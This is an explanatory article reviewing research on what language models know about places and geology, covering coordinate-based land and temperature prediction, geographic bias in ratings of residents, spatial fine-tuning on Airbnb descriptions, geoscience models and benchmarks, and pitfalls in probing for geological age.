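Some models can roughly tell land from water given only coordinates. The forum post *how does a blind model see the earth* tested many chat models by asking whether points on a grid covering the globe were land or water, then colouring a map by the probabilities. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, answered "land" everywhere. The map from the 7-billion-parameter version had separate smooth blobs roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania are, and the maps from the best large models showed recognisable continents.

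The author argues that memorised locations would have produced spikes of land around well-known cities instead of smooth blobs. That is reasonable, but some of the pattern comes from the digits, since one Qwen map has a faint cross where latitude and longitude are the same number. *GPSBench* also provides evidence against memorised strings, because adding random noise to coordinates barely changed how often models identified the place. This test is weak for countries, as a slightly shifted point is usually still in the same country.

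Temperature is easier to predict than population because it varies gradually and depends heavily on latitude. In *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues (2025) asked models for the average July temperature at 15,395 points on land. Most models had typical errors of 3 to 6 °C when the prompt included the country, region and nearest city. Leaving out these names raised the error by 27% on average. GPT-5-mini's error rose from 3.7 to 5.6 °C, but the errors of several weaker models hardly changed.

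The largest errors were in the mountains. GPT-5 was off by 1.9 °C below 500 metres and by more than 11 °C above 2,500 metres, where its estimates were usually too warm. It estimated average warming between 1950–1974 and 2000–2024 at 0.96 °C, close to the measured 1.05 °C, but its estimates of where the warming was greatest barely correlated with the measurements.

*Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions of temperature and population density. It tested six decision models, which output probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The models rated 2,000 locations from coordinates alone, from an address alone or from the full GeoLLM prompt, without fine-tuning on the task. For temperature, the rank correlation with the true values was 0.82 to 0.88 from coordinates and 0.91 to 0.96 from addresses. For population density, the correlation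 for five of the models was only 0.34 to 0.40 from coordinates, but 0.74 to 0.80 from addresses.

The exception was OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which reached 0.70 on population density from coordinates alone. So at least one recent model can predict local conditions fairly well from coordinates, though the test doesn't show whether it first identifies the town.

A language model may hold information about a place even when it answers questions about that place poorly. In *Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025), a linear model trained on language models' activations estimated statistics such as county unemployment better than the language models' written answers did. A few dozen labelled examples were enough to train it.

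### Lower ratings for poorer places

Predictions about places can also be systematically unfair. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (Manvi, Khanna and colleagues, 2024), the GeoLLM team dropped the fine-tuning because it might have introduced its own biases. They asked five models to rate locations on measurable quantities and on residents' attractiveness, morality, intelligence, likability and work ethic. There are no correct ratings of places on these personal qualities, so an unbiased model should give every place the same rating, answer at random or refuse.

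The researchers measured bias by

$$B = \rho(x, y)\cdot \mathrm{MAD}(x)\cdot a^2,$$

where $x$ is the list of ratings and $y$ is the infant survival rate at each location, a rough indicator of living conditions. The rank correlation $\rho$ shows whether better-off places get higher ratings. MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and $a$ is the share of questions the model answers. A model that refuses half the questions has its score cut to a quarter.

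Averaged over the five qualities, the score ranged from 0.09 for Llama 2 70B to 0.54 for Gemini Pro. Gemini Pro's highest score was 0.77, for morality. Its correlation for morality was 0.63, so its morality ratings must have differed from their mean by at least 1.2 points on average. The models gave their lowest ratings mainly to places in Africa, South Asia and parts of the Middle East.

A bias score near zero can hide a biased ranking. GPT-4 Turbo had a bias score of 0.01 for its ratings of residents' intelligence, and its most likely ratings had a correlation of 0.22 with infant survival. When Manvi and colleagues instead averaged all the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, the correlation rose to 0.59. Wongso and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-6 Luna, which rated residents' intelligence at about 5.0 almost everywhere, but the tiny differences between places still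 correlated with infant mortality.

All six models rated places with worse living conditions lower on all five qualities, even when given only coordinates. Coordinates give little information about whether a point is in a town or a field, but they were apparently enough to bring out a stereotype about the region. Most of the bias was already present in the language models that developers had used to build the decision models.

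The 2024 study also found errors on measurable quantities. Models ranked places in Africa and India too low on population density, although they could state the populations of these areas when asked.

### Describing unseen parts of two cities

A model that has learned how conditions vary across a city should be able to describe a block it has read nothing about. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, using Airbnb listings from Los Angeles and London. They used a language model to extract phrases about location, such as "Three blocks from the nearest beach", and obtained over 220,000 pairs of coordinates and descriptions for each city.

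They divided each city into squares and kept a random 20% of the squares out of training. The squares were about 550 metres across in Los Angeles and 1.2 kilometres in London. They then fine-tuned three models, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B, to describe a location, which they supplied in one of five ways:

- the number of its grid square
- a geohash, a short code whose first characters give the rough area and whose later ones narrow it down
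- the coordinates as text
- a continuous encoding
- the coordinates as text followed by the continuous encoding

The continuous encoding is a list of 144 numbers that a fixed formula computes from the coordinates, so that nearby points get similar lists. If $PE(x)$ is the list for location $x$, a trained matrix $A$ turns it into

$$Z_x = PE(x)\,A,$$

a vector of the same size as those for ordinary tokens, which takes the place of a token in the prompt.

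Each model wrote four descriptions $\hat y_r$ of a location, which the researchers compared with the $M$ real ones $y_j$. If $s$ measures how similar two phrases are in meaning, the score is

$$P = \frac14\sum_{r}\max_j s(\hat y_r, y_j), \qquad R = \frac1M\sum_j \max_r s(\hat y_r, y_j), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

$P$ is high when each generated phrase resembles some real one, and $R$ is high when each real phrase has a close match among the generated ones. These are the scores averaged over the three models:

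| Location given as | Los Angeles, seen | Los Angeles, unseen | London, seen | London, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid square | 0.539 | 0.491 | 0.559 | 0.518 |
| Geohash | 0.553 | 0.538 | 0.573 | 0.540 |
| Text | 0.559 | 0.537 | 0.578 | 0.557 |
| Continuous encoding | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.573 | 0.561 |
| Text and encoding | 0.555 | 0.546 | 0.576 | 0.561 |

Text coordinates worked best for places in the training data, probably because exact coordinates serve as a unique label for each memorised description. In unseen squares, the continuous encoding did slightly better than text. Every method except the grid number beat copying descriptions from the four nearest training locations, which scored 0.521 in Los Angeles and 0.531 in London.

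The advantage over text is small, at 0.010 in Los Angeles and 0.004 in London, and most of it comes from GPT-OSS. Chu and colleagues fine-tuned each combination only once, so it is unclear how much of the difference is luck. However, the encoding's lead grew with distance from the training data. Among the most distant fifth of locations, the encoding alone scored highest in five of the six combinations of model and city, and text with the encoding scored highest in the sixth. These distances are still within a city, though, and the centre of an isolated unseen square in Los Angeles is less than 300 metres from its edge.

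The researchers also used the generated descriptions to help train a separate model that finds the location matching a description. Adding descriptions from the continuous encoding increased the rate at which this model ranked the correct location in the top 1% of the map by 0.63 percentage points. None of the other versions produced a statistically significant improvement.

In a small test, the Gemma models estimated how far seven unseen locations were from Los Angeles airport. The true distances ranged from 1.3 to 21.3 miles. With the continuous encoding, the estimates rose from 2.5 miles for the nearest location to about 25 for the distant ones. The grid version's estimates were all between 10.5 and 14 miles, but its average error was smaller, at 4.7 miles against 5.6, because the encoding version overestimated every distance.

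### Whether the models contain a spatial field

Chu and colleagues argue that the continuous encoding encourages a "latent spatial field" inside the model, a learned mapping that connects knowledge about different locations through their positions. They looked for this field with probes and cluster maps.

To probe the models, the researchers gave them a description, asked for its coordinates, and trained a small nonlinear network at each of five layers to predict the location from the activations. All the fine-tuned models had lower errors than the originals, and the errors were usually lowest near the last layer. The version trained with the encoding did about as well as the version trained with coordinates as text, and often better. The researchers find this notable because the text version had seen the actual coordinates beside each description during training. But the encoding also specifies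 each exact position, using different numbers, so both versions had the chance to link descriptions to locations.

The probes also don't test unseen areas, because the researchers split the training descriptions at random and descriptions of the same street could be on both sides of the split.

To make the cluster maps, the researchers gave the models locations across each city and recorded the activation just before the first word of the description. They sorted these activations into ten clusters without using the coordinates, then coloured each location on a map by its cluster. The maps from the original models, which received coordinates as text, showed only weak bands. Fine-tuning on text produced broken-up regions in Qwen and Gemma and little order in GPT-OSS, while the continuous encoding produced large connected regions in all three.

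Nearby points start with similar numbers, so the model would produce connected regions even if it simply passed the encoding along. A control experiment confirmed this by clustering the encoding alone, which also divided each city into neat regions. But the encoding can't explain why the coasts around Santa Monica and Long Beach, which are far apart, fell into the same cluster. The model must have learned from the descriptions that these areas are alike. This is the best evidence for a field that carries geographic meaning, but it is one example that the researchers picked out by eye.

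The study shows that fine-tuning can teach a language model to use a continuous location signal and fill small gaps between known places. All the models with connected maps had trained on thousands of locations with that signal as input, so the study doesn't show that ordinary pretraining produces such maps. It also doesn't show that the models had learned little about the two cities in pretraining. Chu and colleagues infer this because two of the three original models scored below randomly chosen descriptions, but those descriptions were real Airbnb phrases, so they had the right style even when they were about the wrong place.

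The researchers didn't alter the activations to test whether the descriptions changed. One could shift the activation for an inland point towards the coastal cluster and check whether the model starts to mention the beach. If intermediate shifts produced descriptions of the streets in between, that would be much stronger evidence of a continuous field than a connected map is.

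## Geological knowledge

A single value for a point on a map cannot describe the history of the rock beneath it. Around Cork, for example, the ridges are mostly red sandstone from the Devonian period, and the valley floors are largely limestone from the Carboniferous period that followed. The younger rock lies lower because movements of the Earth's crust folded both into ridges and troughs, and erosion then stripped the limestone from the ridges. A model could memorise the rock type at many places without knowing this history.

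Geological time is divided into nested units. A rock 70 million years old belongs to the Maastrichtian age, which is part of the Late Cretaceous epoch, the Cretaceous period and the Mesozoic era. A model may identify the era correctly but get the period wrong, or identify the period without being able to give the age in years.

Geologists infer most geological events from surviving evidence because nobody saw them happen. In an undisturbed sequence, each layer is younger than the one beneath it. A fault or a body of once-molten rock is younger than the layers it cuts. Mosser (2026), in *Geo-Strat-RL*, notes that geologists usually combine exposed rock, drilled cores, well logs, several seismic images and regional context, and often revise their interpretation.

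### Models trained on geoscience papers

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) presented K2, which they describe as the first large language model for geoscience. They further trained LLaMA-7B, a general model from Meta, on 5.5 billion tokens. About 3.9 billion came from 1.1 million open-access papers, 1.5 billion from Wikipedia pages and the rest from paper abstracts and other metadata. They then trained it to follow instructions, partly on questions from databases of minerals, fossils and earthquakes. When they converted the papers to text, they kept the figure captions but not the figures.

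GeoBench, the benchmark compiled to test K2, has more than 1,500 objective questions and 939 that need a written answer. The questions come from China's entrance examination for postgraduate study and from American Advanced Placement tests in geology, geography and environmental science. K2 did better than general models of similar size.

*GeoGalactica* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up model with 30 billion parameters, built by much of the same team. They started from Galactica, a model trained on scientific documents, and trained it further on 65 billion tokens of geoscience text and a million instruction examples. They tested the new model on GeoBench and had senior geoscientists judge its definitions of terms, its answers to questions at three levels of difficulty and its titles for research papers.

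These tests cover what a student could learn from a textbook. A correct answer shows that a model can produce a fact or an explanation, but its training data may contain a very similar sentence. The tests don't show whether the model could work out the order of events at a site nobody has described.

Newer models start with more general knowledge and often need much less extra training. In *Geo-Expert*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on only 11,518 questions and answers drawn from geology textbooks, with written-out reasoning included. They then tested the models on 387 questions, using GPT-4o to score the answers out of 10 with reference answers written by geology professors. Training raised Qwen3-32B's score from 5.00 to 6.82, close to the 7.15 of GPT-5.4, a much larger general model.

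Some of this gain may come from recognising that a question is about geology. Asked what happens when a "wedge" thickens locally, GPT-4o wrote about cracked concrete and carbon-fibre repairs, while the geology-trained Qwen3-8B correctly described the movement of rock along faults.

The test also favours these models. Its questions came from the same textbooks as the training examples, and the researchers kept only those on which their 8B model scored within four points of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. This removed the questions on which their model did much worse. Guo and colleagues acknowledge the selection bias and describe the test as a stress test, not an estimate of general performance on geology.

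### Reading a history from a cross-section

In Mosser's test, models reconstruct a sequence of geological events from a picture. A program starts with a basement of old rock, deposits layers on it, and may then tilt them, break them with faults, inject molten rock or erode the top before adding younger layers. The model receives only the final cross-section, with no labels or arrows, and has to list the events in order. Its answer can be checked against the actual sequence because the program created it.

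The main score combines ten measures, including whether the answer is in the required format. The geology score averages only the seven measures of geological content. On 100 diagrams with about ten events each, GPT-5.5 got a main score of 0.747 and a geology score of 0.668. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model that accepts images, got 0.311 and 0.287. Mosser then trained Qwen3-VL-4B by reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 answers per diagram, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Its scores rose to 0.740 and 0.664, almost level with GPT-5.5.

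Much of this improvement came from learning the format. Only 43% of the untrained model's answers were in a form the scoring program could read, and the others scored zero on everything. Among the readable answers, its average geology score was therefore

$$\frac{0.287}{0.430} \approx 0.67,$$

the same as after training. The readable answers may have come mostly from simpler diagrams, so training could have taught more geology than this suggests. Mosser acknowledges that some of the gain is in format and recommends separating the two.

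The model trained on diagrams also improved on synthetic seismic images of the same histories, from 0.220 to 0.639 on the geology score. Much of this gain again came from formatting, since only 38.6% of the untrained model's answers were readable. Those answers averaged 0.57, so the remaining gain is modest. This is some evidence that the model learned more than how the diagrams look, but the same program generated both kinds of image from the same types of history.

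Scores on individual types of event are harder to interpret. They were lowest for unconformities, the surfaces left where erosion removed rock before younger layers covered it, at 0.391 for GPT-5.5 and 0.328 for the trained Qwen. The scores for intrusions, which are bodies of once-molten rock, were 0.627 and 0.618, but these are inflated because any readable answer scores 1 on a diagram without an intrusion. The 100 diagrams contain only 40 intrusions in total, so at least 60 diagrams have none. On the diagrams that do contain an intrusion, GPT-5.5 averaged at most $(0.627 - 0.60)/0.40$, or about 0.07.

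The scoring method may explain part of this failure, because it compares the order of events position by position. Suppose the true sequence is three deposits, a tilt, a fault, an erosion and two more deposits. A model that misses only the tilt still has the other seven events in the right order, but each event after the tilt moves up one place. Only four of the eight positions then match, and a small penalty for length brings the order score to 0.47. The program also checks an intrusion's details at its expected position, so a model can lose those marks by missing one earlier event.

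A model needs the rules about layers and cuts to do this task, but its score also depends on whether it can see faint boundaries and count events correctly, so low scores are weak evidence that it lacks the rules. Describing the same cross-sections in words, for example "the dike cuts layers 1 to 3 but not layer 4", could test knowledge of the rules separately. The high scores should also be compared with a baseline, such as a fixed answer that follows the program's usual sequence, because a model could learn that sequence from thousands of training diagrams. Mosser lists tests on human geologists as future work.

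### Removing the names of rock formations

A geologist can infer a lot about rocks from the name of their formation. In the North Sea, the Balder Formation contains tuff, which is hardened volcanic ash. On two common well logs, tuff looks much like ordinary shale, but it is stiffer, so sound travels through it differently. A geologist who knows the formation's name can therefore interpret readings that are ambiguous by themselves.

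Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Well-Log Reconstruction with Pre-trained Geological Knowledge*, combined this kind of information with six measurements in well logs from the Norwegian North Sea to reconstruct two missing curves, density and the travel time of sound. They trained on eight wells and tested on two.

They divided each test well into sections about 20 metres long and asked a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to estimate the probabilities of six rock classes in each section. The prompt included the region, depth, formation name, a summary of the six logs, and statistics for the same formation in the training wells, such as how common each rock class was. A separate neural network then used the estimated classes to predict the missing curves. The table shows the average $R^2$ for each source of the classes.

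| Source of the rock classes | Middle half of curves missing | Whole curves missing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, full prompt | 0.955 | 0.906 |
| DeepSeek-V3, formation names removed | 0.934 | 0.870 |
| Random forest, logs only | 0.944 | 0.881 |
| No rock classes | 0.936 | 0.871 |
| True rock classes | 0.959 | 0.916 |

The scores in the first column are higher partly because they include the half of each curve that the researchers already had.

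Without the names, using DeepSeek-V3 helped no more than leaving out rock classes, and less than using a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. The share of volcanic tuff that DeepSeek-V3 identified in the first test well fell from 83.7% to zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from what the model learned about rock layers in pretraining.

The experiment doesn't isolate what the model already knew about geology, because the full prompt supplied much of that information. If the prompt's statistics showed that tuff was common in the Balder Formation in nearby wells, the model could have answered "tuff" without having read about the formation before. The researchers describe the reduced prompt as numerical summaries without formation names, so it's unclear whether it still included those statistics.

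The better comparison is with a random forest that also received the formation names and could learn from the training wells what each formation usually contains. The random forest found 33% of the tuff in the first well and 55% in the second, compared with 84% and 74% for DeepSeek-V3. On a score that averages over all six classes and also penalises false alarms, DeepSeek-V3 led by 9.9 points in the first well but only 2.4 in the second. This suggests the language model adds something, though with only two wells it is hard to know how much.

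Group membership could account for part of this too. DeepSeek-V3 found 100% of the tuff within the tuff interval of the Balder Formation, but it would have got the same result by answering "tuff" for the whole interval. A stricter test would replace "Balder Formation" with an invented name and keep all the statistics. Any loss of accuracy would then come from removing what the model already associated with the name. Swapping the names of two formations would show whether the model follows the name or the measurements when they disagree.

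### A typical age for a lunar plain

General knowledge can also lead a model to the wrong answer. Most of the dark lava plains on the Moon, called maria, are roughly 3.5 billion years old, but some are much younger. A model that has learned the typical age might give that age for any plain without using the evidence from the site.

Sander, Wohlfarth and Wöhler (2026), in *Verifiably Grounded Machine Interpretation of Lunar Geology*, tested a system that writes geological descriptions of areas of the Moon about 51 by 67 kilometres in size. One network processes maps of brightness, elevation, colour and rock units, then passes a summary to Qwen2.5-7B, a language model the researchers had fine-tuned on descriptions of the Moon. The training descriptions began with facts measured from the maps, so that the model could not reproduce them without using the maps.

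This worked fairly well for describing the surface. Replacing the maps with those of another area changed the model's most likely next token at 52% of positions, so the text depends on the site. The model also usually gave ages only where they made sense. It stated an age for 73% of areas on the maria but only 1.5% of those in the highlands, where no lava age applies.

The model's ages were no more accurate than a fixed guess. On 93 areas with a published date, its average error when it stated an age was 0.413 billion years, while always answering 3.5 billion years gave an error of 0.407 billion. In another test, the researchers trained a version of the model without any dates from the eastern part of a large plain called Oceanus Procellarum. Both this version and the original gave ages of about 3.45 billion years there, although the lava is younger. The general models tested, including Claude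 Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, were also no more accurate than a fixed guess.

Dating an area of this size is hard even with the right evidence. Researchers date a lunar surface by counting craters, because older surfaces have had more time to collect them. They calibrated the method with rock samples brought back by the Apollo and Luna missions. For a surface $T$ billion years old, the expected number of craters at least one kilometre across, per square kilometre, is

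$$N = 5.44 \times 10^{-14}\,\bigl(e^{6.93T} - 1\bigr) + 8.38 \times 10^{-4}\,T .$$

An area of 51 by 67 kilometres should therefore have about 17 such craters if it is 3.5 billion years old and about 6 if it is 2.1 billion years old. Counts this small vary a lot by chance. Even predictions from the true crater counts had an average error of 0.361 billion years, compared with 0.449 billion for guessing the same age for every area in that set.

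Sander and colleagues used probes to test whether the visual part of the system contained information about age. They left out one dated rock unit at a time, so no probe could score well by recognising a unit from its training data. The probe's error was 0.429 billion years, slightly lower than the fixed guess's error. The probe's error was almost the same on the summary that goes to the language model. They conclude that the weak signal reaches the language model, which fails to use it.

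That is plausible, but none of the probes read the language model's activations, so the experiment can't show where the signal disappears. A visual network with random weights also gave nearly the same rank correlation with age, so the signal comes from how the system initially encodes the maps, not from anything the visual network learned about geology.

The model did use a published date when the researchers put one in its prompt. Its average error fell to 0.087 billion years when that date was correct, but was 1.38 billion years when the lookup had supplied the date of a different rock unit. Sander and colleagues recommend that such systems look up dates instead of relying on ages stored in the model.

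This is good evidence that a model can give a typical value instead of using local evidence, but it doesn't show how the model learned that value. The researchers had trained it on thousands of sentences giving ages for the maria, so the tendency could come from that training instead of pretraining. They suggest that training only slightly penalises a model for always giving the typical age when most of the correct ages are similar, but they did not test this.

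### No one has looked inside

Wang and colleagues left geoscience out of their 2024 survey, and there still appears to be no published probing, patching or circuit study of geological knowledge in a language model. The lunar probing study comes closest, but it only examines representations just before they enter the language model.

A method used to study biological concepts could also be a starting point for studying geological knowledge in language models. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) looked for features in a Gemma model that respond to biological concepts. They kept features that were more active on a biology textbook than on a history textbook and a geology textbook, then linked those that were often active in the same sentences. The resulting map of concepts roughly followed the chapters of the biology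 book.

Their filter would discard features specific to geology, but one could reverse the roles of the two textbooks to keep them. This would show which geological topics have their own features and which occur together. It wouldn't show whether the model encodes their order, because a link based on shared sentences is the same in both directions. For example, "Jurassic" and "Cretaceous" could be strongly linked whichever came first.

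*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* cites other work that applies sparse autoencoders to weather and geophysical models. Those models work with physical data, so the results don't transfer directly to language models, which learn from text.

The models needed for a first study already exist. Deng and colleagues released K2, a version of LLaMA-7B trained further on geoscience text. Researchers could run the same probe on both models to see what the extra text changed. Lin and colleagues released snapshots of GeoGalactica from the first three quarters of its further training. Researchers could use these to study when geological knowledge appears, as Hakimi and colleagues did for simpler facts in OLMo.

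### Why a probe for geological age could mislead

An obvious first experiment would repeat Gurnee and Tegmark's with the names of fossils or rock formations as inputs and their ages as the values to predict. A high $R^2$ in such an experiment would mean very little, as the following calculation shows.

The International Chronostratigraphic Chart, the standard geological time scale, divides the time since the start of the Cambrian into twelve periods. In a recent edition, rounded to 0.1 million years, they are:

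| Period | Began (million years ago) | Length (million years) |
|---|---|---|
| Cambrian | 538.8 | 51.9 |
| Ordovician | 486.9 | 43.8 |
| Silurian | 443.1 | 23.5 |
| Devonian | 419.6 | 60.7 |
| Carboniferous | 358.9 | 60.0 |
| Permian | 298.9 | 47.0 |
| Triassic | 251.9 | 50.5 |
| Jurassic | 201.4 | 58.3 |
| Cretaceous | 143.1 | 77.1 |
| Paleogene | 66.0 | 43.0 |
| Neogene | 23.0 | 20.4 |
| Quaternary | 2.6 | 2.6 |

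Suppose the samples are spread evenly over the whole $T = 538.8$ million years. Values spread evenly over a length $L$ have a variance of $L^2/12$. A period of length $L_i$ contains a share $L_i/T$ of the samples, so the average variance within periods is

$$\sum_i \frac{L_i}{T}\cdot\frac{L_i^2}{12} = \frac{\sum_i L_i^3}{12\,T} .$$

Dividing this by the total variance, $T^2/12$, gives the share of the variance that lies within periods:

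$$\frac{\sum_i L_i^3}{T^3} \approx \frac{1.65 \text{ million}}{156.4 \text{ million}} \approx 0.0106 .$$

A probe that always predicts the midpoint of a sample's geological period has an $R^2$ of about 0.989. Using only the sample's era (Paleozoic, Mesozoic or Cenozoic) gives 0.81. A high $R^2$ can therefore come from broad categories alone. Barenholtz found the same problem with countries, where the country alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.96 or more.

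The period-only probe is typically off by about 16 million years, and its dates can't show the relative ages of formations from the same period. For example, the Lista, Sele and Balder formations of the North Sea formed in that order early in the Paleogene, but the probe would date all three to 44.5 million years ago, the middle of the period.

As with countries, knowing the order within periods would barely change the score. A correlation of 0.5 with the true ages within each period would raise $R^2$ only from 0.989 to 0.992.

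A better experiment would first remove the differences between periods, as Barenholtz did for countries, and then report how well a probe orders new samples within each period. It would also have to exclude names that contain a date or a geological period. It should use spelling and static word vectors as baselines, since fossils with similar names may be close relatives of similar age.

Removing the periods isn't enough, because a model with a separate feature for each of the twelve ages of the Cretaceous could still appear to order samples smoothly. Researchers could repeat the test within each age that has enough precisely dated samples. But an age often lasts only a few million years, so knowing the age is already close to knowing the date. The main question is whether the model or the probe puts the ages in order.

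A held-out group test addresses that question, for example by leaving the whole Jurassic out of the probe's training data. If the model has a feature for the Mesozoic, the probe might place Jurassic samples between the Triassic and the Cretaceous but still fail to put them in order. Researchers should therefore score the order within the missing period as well as its average position, and repeat the test with a whole era left out.

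If a probe passed these tests, the next step would be to find out whether the model uses the information. One could ask the model which of two formations is older and shift the activation for one of them along the probe's direction, in steps equivalent to a few million years. If the model uses this information to compare ages, its answer should change when the shifted age passes the age of the other formation, and shifts of the same size in random directions should have little effect.
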